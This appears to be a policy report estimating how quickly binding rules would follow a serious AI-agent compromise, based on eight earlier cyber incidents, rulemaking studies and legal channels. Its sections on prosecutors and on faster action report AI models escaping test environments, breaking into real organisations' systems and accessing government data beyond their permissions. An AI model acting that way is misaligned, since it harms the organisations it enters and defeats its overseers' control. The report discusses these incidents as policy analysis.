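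More than half of the time passed before the public saw a proposal. GAO's figures for the 16 rules work out to about 2.6 years from the official start to the proposal and 1.6 years from the proposal to the final rule. The start dates are the agencies' own estimates, and officials said staff sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start.

By this standard, TSA was slow, proposing its pipeline and rail rule three and a half years after the Colonial shutdown. HHS was quick, taking 310 days, because it had already planned to revise its rule. All three proposed rules have now been pending longer than GAO's average of about 19 months from proposal to final rule. CISA's has been pending for 32 months, TSA's for 25 and HHS's for 23.

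More recent studies differ on how serious the problem is, partly because they count different rules. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covers 361 rules and reports a median of 401 days from the first notice to the final rule, with 46% taking less than a year. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* focuses on economically significant rules and reports an average of 4.4 years for those that began with an advance notice, an extra stage in which the agency asks for views before drafting a proposal. TSA's rule also began with an advance notice, and by December 2026 it had been under way for just over four years.

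The rules that followed cyber incidents more closely resemble the economically significant rules studied by Public Citizen, a consumer group, since they are expensive and cover many companies. *Public Citizen*, an article about that research in the trade magazine Safety+Health, reports that economically significant rules completed in 2016 took an average of 3.8 years, compared with a usual 2.4 years. Public Citizen wants the government to regulate faster, but its figures are close to GAO's.

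Broader laws also take longer to produce rules. A study of the Interior Department, described in The Regulatory Review, found that the median time between a statute giving the department new powers and its first draft rule was just over a year for narrow grants of power and many years for broad ones. This may help explain the long wait under the 2022 incident-reporting law, which covers 16 sectors, although Congress also built much of that wait into the law's deadlines.

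Most of these averages, like the 485-day average, leave out rules that agencies abandoned or are still writing. The true delays are therefore longer, and a prediction of when HHS will finish based on these studies would probably be too early.

Scholars have argued for decades over the ossification thesis, the claim that procedure makes rulemaking slow. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined federal rules from 1950 to 1990 and found only weak and mixed evidence for it. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, from the GW Regulatory Studies Center, replied that many people with direct experience of agencies consider ossification a serious problem. TSA issued its directives quickly but has not finished its rule, which supports the reply, although an agency's low interest in finishing a rule could produce a similar gap.

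### What theories of crisis lawmaking predict

The political scientist John Kingdon offered the best-known account of how an event turns into a law. As Romano summarises it in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, a "focusing event" and a shift in public mood move a problem to the top of legislators' agenda. This opens a "policy window" for a limited time, during which people who already favour a policy present it as the solution.

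Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, defined focusing events more precisely as sudden, fairly rare, harmful events that officials and the public learn of at about the same time. Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare fit that definition best. MOVEit fits poorly because its victims came to light over several months, as does Salt Typhoon because officials had probably been investigating it before the press reported it.

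These theories predict attention better than they predict mandates. The Change Healthcare attack prompted two congressional hearings on one day and several bills, but no law. Kingdon's idea of ready-made solutions predicts mandates better, since the Australian penalties, the EU's product law and TSA's first controls all relied on earlier work. His theory also accounts for Change Healthcare, where HHS took ten months to complete a proposal and the policy window closed when the administration changed. However, such windows are easier to identify afterwards than in advance, so the theory offers little help with predicting dates.

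Romano, a law professor at Yale, thinks laws passed through such windows are usually bad. Her examples come from finance, chiefly the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the global financial crisis. She argues that legislators seeking re-election must be seen to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they adopt proposals designed for other problems. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* adds that the resulting laws are very hard to repeal. Romano's remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless legislators review and renew it.

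She also argues that legislators hand difficult decisions to agencies so that they can take credit for acting and blame the agency for any failure. Dodd-Frank called for 400 final rules, and agencies had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary. The 2022 incident-reporting law fits her argument well. Congress could say it had responded to Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds, and CISA has had to deal with the objections since.

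Her argument fits cybersecurity less well in two respects. First, investigators often find the technical cause of a break-in within weeks, whereas economists can disagree for years about the causes of a financial crisis. Intruders entered Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare through remote-access systems that needed only a password, and regulators allege the same of Medibank. A rule requiring multifactor authentication would be a sensible response to all three, however quickly a government wrote it.

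The cases also differ in how easily their rules can be undone. Romano found that Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from one costly requirement of Sarbanes-Oxley. Agencies created the software attestations and the FCC's duty without a new statute, and soon cancelled both. Romano's concern about permanence applies better to the Californian and EU laws, which a legislature would have to repeal.

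TSA's first pipeline controls are the best evidence for her view that hurried rules fit badly. But TSA must renew its directives each year, which works much like a sunset clause. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013) explains that such clauses are meant to give regulators a second chance to "get it right". TSA took that chance when it rewrote the controls in 2022.

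Defenders of crisis laws object that a sunset clause mainly helps the industry. Public attention fades within months of a disaster, but companies and their lobbyists keep following the issue, so a review several years later would favor the companies. The software attestations and the FCC ruling support this objection, since both ended with little public notice after industry groups or the government turned against them.

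Agencies can also act first and consult afterwards, without setting an expiry date. GAO's 2026 study found that agencies asked for comments on 99% of major interim final rules issued without a prior proposal, and received comments on 94%. They could then correct mistakes while companies were complying. This would answer part of Romano's criticism, because the government would learn from the companies affected without leaving a known weakness open for the three or four years that an ordinary rule takes. The drawback is that companies may have to pay for equipment or staff that a later version of the rule does not require.

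## How soon binding rules would follow a serious AI-agent compromise

If an AI agent did serious damage at a federal agency or a large private company, some government would probably issue a binding order within six months. Industry-wide security rules for AI would more likely take about three years. Both estimates are based on the eight earlier cases, adjusted for how AI companies differ from pipelines and telephone networks.

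### Wording the question

A forecast needs terms that let people who disagree about it tell later who was right. Here, a serious compromise is an incident in which an AI agent breaks into computer systems, or attackers get in by taking over an agent. It must also pass one of two tests:

- a federal agency reports it to Congress as a "major incident", a category that the White House budget office defines;
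- it stops a private service with at least five million users for 24 hours or more.

The victim, the agent's developer or a government must confirm the agent's role within 90 days. The Hugging Face breach meets neither test. One of the autumn intrusions may have met the first, since CISA has not said which agencies they affected. The forecast is for the next such compromise, counted from the day it becomes public.

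The first binding order means the same here as in the eight cases. An order to patch the program through which an agent got in would count, as would a letter to a single company. The sector-wide mandate must require safeguards from a whole class of organisations, such as all large AI developers or every bank that lets agents into customers' accounts. A new law in one state would count, as California's did after Mirai, but a law already in force before the compromise would not.

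Pending bills complicate this. Congress already has several on AI security. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) describes one on standards for AI agents, which a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced after the Hugging Face breach. If every such bill were treated as a rule already in progress, hardly any AI law could count as a response to an incident. An earlier bill therefore counts as a response if neither chamber had passed it before the compromise and its official explanation cites the compromise. This test is looser than the one that excluded the SEC's rule after MOVEit, and it makes mandates look slightly quicker.

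A prediction market on whether Congress will pass an AI law by a certain date would not measure how soon binding rules follow a serious AI-agent compromise, because it would count laws that require no safeguards and exclude state laws and agency orders.

### The starting figures

If an event happened in time in k of n earlier cases, the starting figure for its estimate is (k+1)/(n+2). This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, keeps a small sample from producing 0% or 100%. For example, the FTC issued no order in any of the eight cases, so the starting figure is (0+1)/(8+2), or 10%.

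Two of the eight incidents led to a sector-wide mandate within six months, which gives a starting estimate of 30%. Because the sample is so small, the same method gives a 95% range of about 7% to 60%. The adjustments that follow are judgements, and someone else could reasonably change any of them by ten percentage points or more.

### What each channel could do in December 2026

CISA could act first. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) told DHS to release binding directives for civilian agencies within 30 days, and CISA issued its patching directive eight days later. But CISA has lost influence as well as staff. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from public discussion of the task force, and that experts warned the group could struggle to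 work with critical infrastructure operators without it. CISA also had only an acting director in November. It could still write a short order, but would find it harder to write a detailed one about agents.

The government could use contract terms to set requirements for AI developers that sell to it. For example, a department could refuse to buy an agent unless its developer had tested it in a certain way. But the administration has already withdrawn the software attestation requirement, and a formal contract rule would probably take years.

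Regulators of particular industries can bind the companies that use agents, but not usually the companies that build them. TSA could order airlines and pipelines to restrict agents within days. Banking regulators could use their supervisory powers on individual banks. They already have a reason to look at agents. According to *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026), several US banks cannot tell whether an agent entering an account is rogue or working for the customer. No regulator has comparable authority over online shops or social networks.

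The FTC could bring a deception case against an AI developer that misdescribed its safeguards. The resulting order might last 20 years, but the agency generally cannot fine a first offender for deception. The White House has been inconsistent about the FTC's role. President Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Five days later he named the FTC's chairman as one of the leaders of a new federal AI task force, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026).

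State law is the most promising way to bind developers. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It mainly applies to developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

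New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade publication The Paypers reported in November that the act gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

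These laws could be enforced after a compromise, but a lawsuit under them would not create a new requirement. The developer writes its own framework, and SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An agent that stopped a payment service for two days might therefore trigger no duty to report. None of the three laws covers a criminal who runs Artex, or a hospital that gives an agent too much access.

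These laws matter to the forecast because a legislature could amend them. California took 23 months to regulate connected devices with no existing law to build on, and adding a duty to isolate test environments to a current law would be a smaller job. However, Duball notes that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions, and that Congress has tried before to override state AI laws.

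The EU AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. Makers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, secure their models and report serious incidents, or face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a maker to restrict or withdraw a model. Separate duties cover high-risk uses such as hiring, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying these from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Act largely exempts testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear how far it would cover a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

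### The export-control letter of June 2026

No US agency has an emergency power over AI developers like TSA's over pipelines, but the Commerce Department used something close to one in June 2026. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a 12 June letter in which the department ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

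Commerce probably relied on export-control regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement by letter, without public comment. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model. The government said it was worried that a trusted partner had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

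The letter shows that a government that prefers voluntary terms will sometimes give a developer a binding order, and can do so in a day. It is a poor model for safety rules because it restricted who could use the models but did not specify how Anthropic should secure them, and it applied to only one company. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that Commerce lifted the limits on 30 June, after 18 days.

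Its legal basis is also doubtful. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled items that their answers might reveal. A developer might win in court, but it would have to comply or risk penalties in the meantime.

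### Estimates by channel

The table gives the chance that each channel produces a new binding instrument within two years because of the compromise. The last two columns are this report's estimates for a compromise at a federal agency and for one that stops a private service.

| Channel | Whom it binds | Earlier cases within two years | Starting figure | Federal agency | Private service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
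| CISA directive | Civilian agencies | 3 of 8 | 40% | 80% | 30% |
| Contract terms | Government suppliers | 1 of 8 | 20% | 35% | 15% |
| Industry regulator | Companies it supervises | 3 of 8 | 40% | 10% | 35% |
| FTC order | One company at a time | 0 of 8 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| New state law | Developers or users of agents in that state | 1 of 8 | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| National statute | Anyone | 1 of 8 | 20% | 10% | 10% |
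| EU action | Developers selling in the EU | 0 of 8 | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Export-control letter | One developer at a time | 0 of 8 | 10% | 25% | 20% |

The three regulators are TSA, the FCC and the Australian supervisor that raised Medibank's capital requirement. The one national statute is Australia's penalties law. The probability of an Act of Congress should be lower because a president who opposes the bill can veto it. The probability of CISA acting doubles for a federal compromise because the victims would be agencies it can command. One incident could lead to several of these actions, so adding the probabilities would overstate the chance of at least one.

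### Why prosecutors cannot fill the gap

Criminal law already applies to everyone, so prosecutors can use it without waiting for a new rule, but the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers only intentional break-ins. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Justice Department policy, which requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. A criminal who uses Artex to attack a bank meets that test, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritise such cases.

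A developer whose model escapes from a test probably does not violate the Act. Anthropic's models, for example, broke into three organisations' systems during tests. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's prompts had told the models they were in a simulation, when a configuration error had left them connected to real systems. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he would not use the Act as it stands to bring charges in these cases. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), thought the company would have to be at least reckless.

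Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser can shop for its users, for getting around Amazon's attempts to block it. In August, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the Act. A company therefore cannot blame its software, but prosecutors still have to find a person who chose to break in, and there may not be one after an agent escapes.

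Some lawyers think the Act can apply more broadly. Paul Ohm, a law professor, told senators that reports of the summer's breaches would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, argued that only the first company to suffer an escape could plead ignorance, since every developer now knows it can happen. This is a strong argument that later escapes are careless, but a weaker one that they are intentional, because a company can know that its model might break out without meaning it to. Robert Morris, convicted under the Act for a 1988 internet worm, had not wanted to cause damage, but he had deliberately sent his program into other people's computers.

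Civil suits could move faster, and the Hugging Face breach has already led to one. Duball describes a class action under California's computer-crime law. The suit also cites SB 53 in arguing that the models' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. A judgment for the plaintiffs would make developers more careful, but it would not set specific security requirements.

Senator Josh Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill based on Hawley's proposal to close the gap. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that it covers operators of agents as well as developers and adds civil liability. Roll Call reported in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) that Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House. Such a law could pass quickly, as Australia's higher penalties did, because nobody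 would need to settle technical details, but without those details it would not be a sector-wide mandate.

### Reasons to expect faster action

The summer's breaches were not isolated. In October Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, cited reports that OpenAI's staff may have missed hundreds, possibly "tens of thousands", of escapes for months. Their letter, described in Johnson (2026), *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, asked for federal standards covering agents that leave test environments or exceed their permissions. They wrote again in November. None of the eight earlier incidents followed so many similar ones in so short a time, so legislators would have trouble calling the next AI-agent compromise a surprise.

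The AI industry may also resist less than usual. Pipeline companies and hospitals mostly fought their rules, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in June that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, provided the law guards against favouritism. But support in principle often weakens once lawyers see a draft, and a company may favour rules that suit its own products.

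A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and Democrats have promised investigations and limits on AI companies. The House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled a hearing for 10 December on readiness for a major AI incident, so Congress will have done some of the groundwork before an incident occurs.

### Reasons to expect slower action

AI developers have no regulator equivalent to TSA or the FCC, which issued the two quickest mandates. This is the main reason to lower the starting figures for the first year.

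The White House has also made its preference for voluntary terms official policy. Its June order sets up a framework under which developers may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before wider release, and says that this section does not authorise mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that some people involved had wanted mandatory testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reported that in September the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. President Trump could veto a bill until January 2029, and Congress rarely overrides a veto.

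Defining an agent is difficult too. A program that buys toilet paper for its user, a model under test and a criminal's copy of Artex all act on their own through tools. A broad definition would also cover automation that companies have run for decades. The state laws avoid the problem by regulating only developers above a certain size, which leaves out small companies whose agents could do as much harm. A legislature could instead impose a vague duty of reasonable care, as California did after Mirai, but it would face the same difficulties with enforcement.

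### The estimates for a sector-wide mandate

The next table shows the arithmetic in percentage points. The last three rows are this report's estimates.

| | 30 days | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases with a mandate by then | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Starting figure | 10% | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| No regulator with authority, and no agreed definition of an agent | −8 | −20 | −20 | −10 | −5 |
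| White House opposition | 0 | −5 | −5 | −10 | 0 |
| State laws ready to amend | 0 | +5 | +10 | +15 | +10 |
| Repeated incidents, public concern, new Congress | 0 | 0 | +5 | +5 | +10 |
| **Either kind of compromise** | **2%** | **10%** | **20%** | **40%** | **65%** |
| Federal agency | 2% | 10% | 15% | 35% | 60% |
| Private service | 2% | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% |

Three of the earlier incidents are less than five years old and have not yet led to a mandate. Counting them as failures gives a five-year starting figure of 50%, close to the 53% from the Kaplan–Meier method. Leaving them out would raise the figure to (4+1)/(5+2), or 71%, but only because that drops slow cases while keeping quick successes.

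White House opposition does not lower the five-year estimate because a different president will take office in 2029. The estimate is higher for a private outage than for a federal breach because the outage's victims would be voters in every state, while the government could respond to a breach of its own systems by tightening its contracts. The difference is small because the Change Healthcare attack showed that a visible disruption may not lead to any rule.

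The chance of a mandate passes 50% a little over three years after the compromise. Enforcement would start later, since laws take time to come into effect after they are signed. SB 53 took about three months and New York's law will have taken about a year, so a company might first face a penalty about four years after the compromise.

### A compromise at a federal agency

If attackers took over an agent that a department uses to process benefit claims and used it to copy millions of records, CISA could order every civilian agency to disconnect the product, as it did with SolarWinds on the first day. If the attackers instead ran their own agents, as in the autumn intrusions, CISA might again issue only advice.

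The estimated chance of a first binding order within 30 days is 60%. This assumes that the two possibilities are equally likely, and that CISA would issue an order 85% of the time in the first and 35% of the time in the second (0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 35% = 60%).

| Horizon | Earlier cases with a first order | Starting figure | Federal agency | Private service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 of 8 | 50% | 60% | 35% |
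| 6 months | 6 of 8 | 70% | 80% | 55% |
| 1 year | 6 of 8 | 70% | 80% | 55% |
| 2 years | 7 of 8 | 80% | 90% | 70% |
| 5 years | 7 of 8 | 80% | 90% | 80% |

The federal figures are all ten points above the starting figures because CISA has authority over the victims. They are no higher because agents have already entered government systems without prompting any known order about agents. Nextgov reported in September that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and tried to hack an Education Department website. Adding the Hugging Face breach as a ninth case, one that led to no order, would lower the 30-day starting figure to (4+1)/(9+2), or 45%.

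Within months of CISA's order, the budget office might issue a memorandum on how departments may use agents. Contract terms for developers could come after that. If the agent were a developer's own model that had escaped from a test, Commerce might also send another export-control letter.

### An outage at a private service

If an AI agent shut down for two days a payment network that millions of people use, the first dispute would be about the cause. When banks, technology companies and airlines had a run of outages in November 2026, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed them to companies rushing to patch flaws that AI scanners had found. During an outage, a company may not know whether an agent or a rushed patch caused it, and an official who wants to avoid new rules could favour the less alarming explanation, the patch, for weeks.

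Once the cause was clear, the response would depend heavily on whether a regulator had emergency power over the affected service. If one did, a binding order within 30 days is perhaps 80% likely, judging by the response to Colonial Pipeline. Otherwise the chance is perhaps 20%, mostly because CISA might order federal agencies to patch a flaw the agent had used. If a quarter of affected services have such a regulator, the overall chance is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20%, or 35%.

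State legislatures would then be the most likely source of a rule for developers. California's legislature normally passes its last bills of the year by mid-September, and the governor signs or vetoes them in the following weeks. An outage in February could lead to a new law by October, but after an outage in late September, a law would probably take another year.
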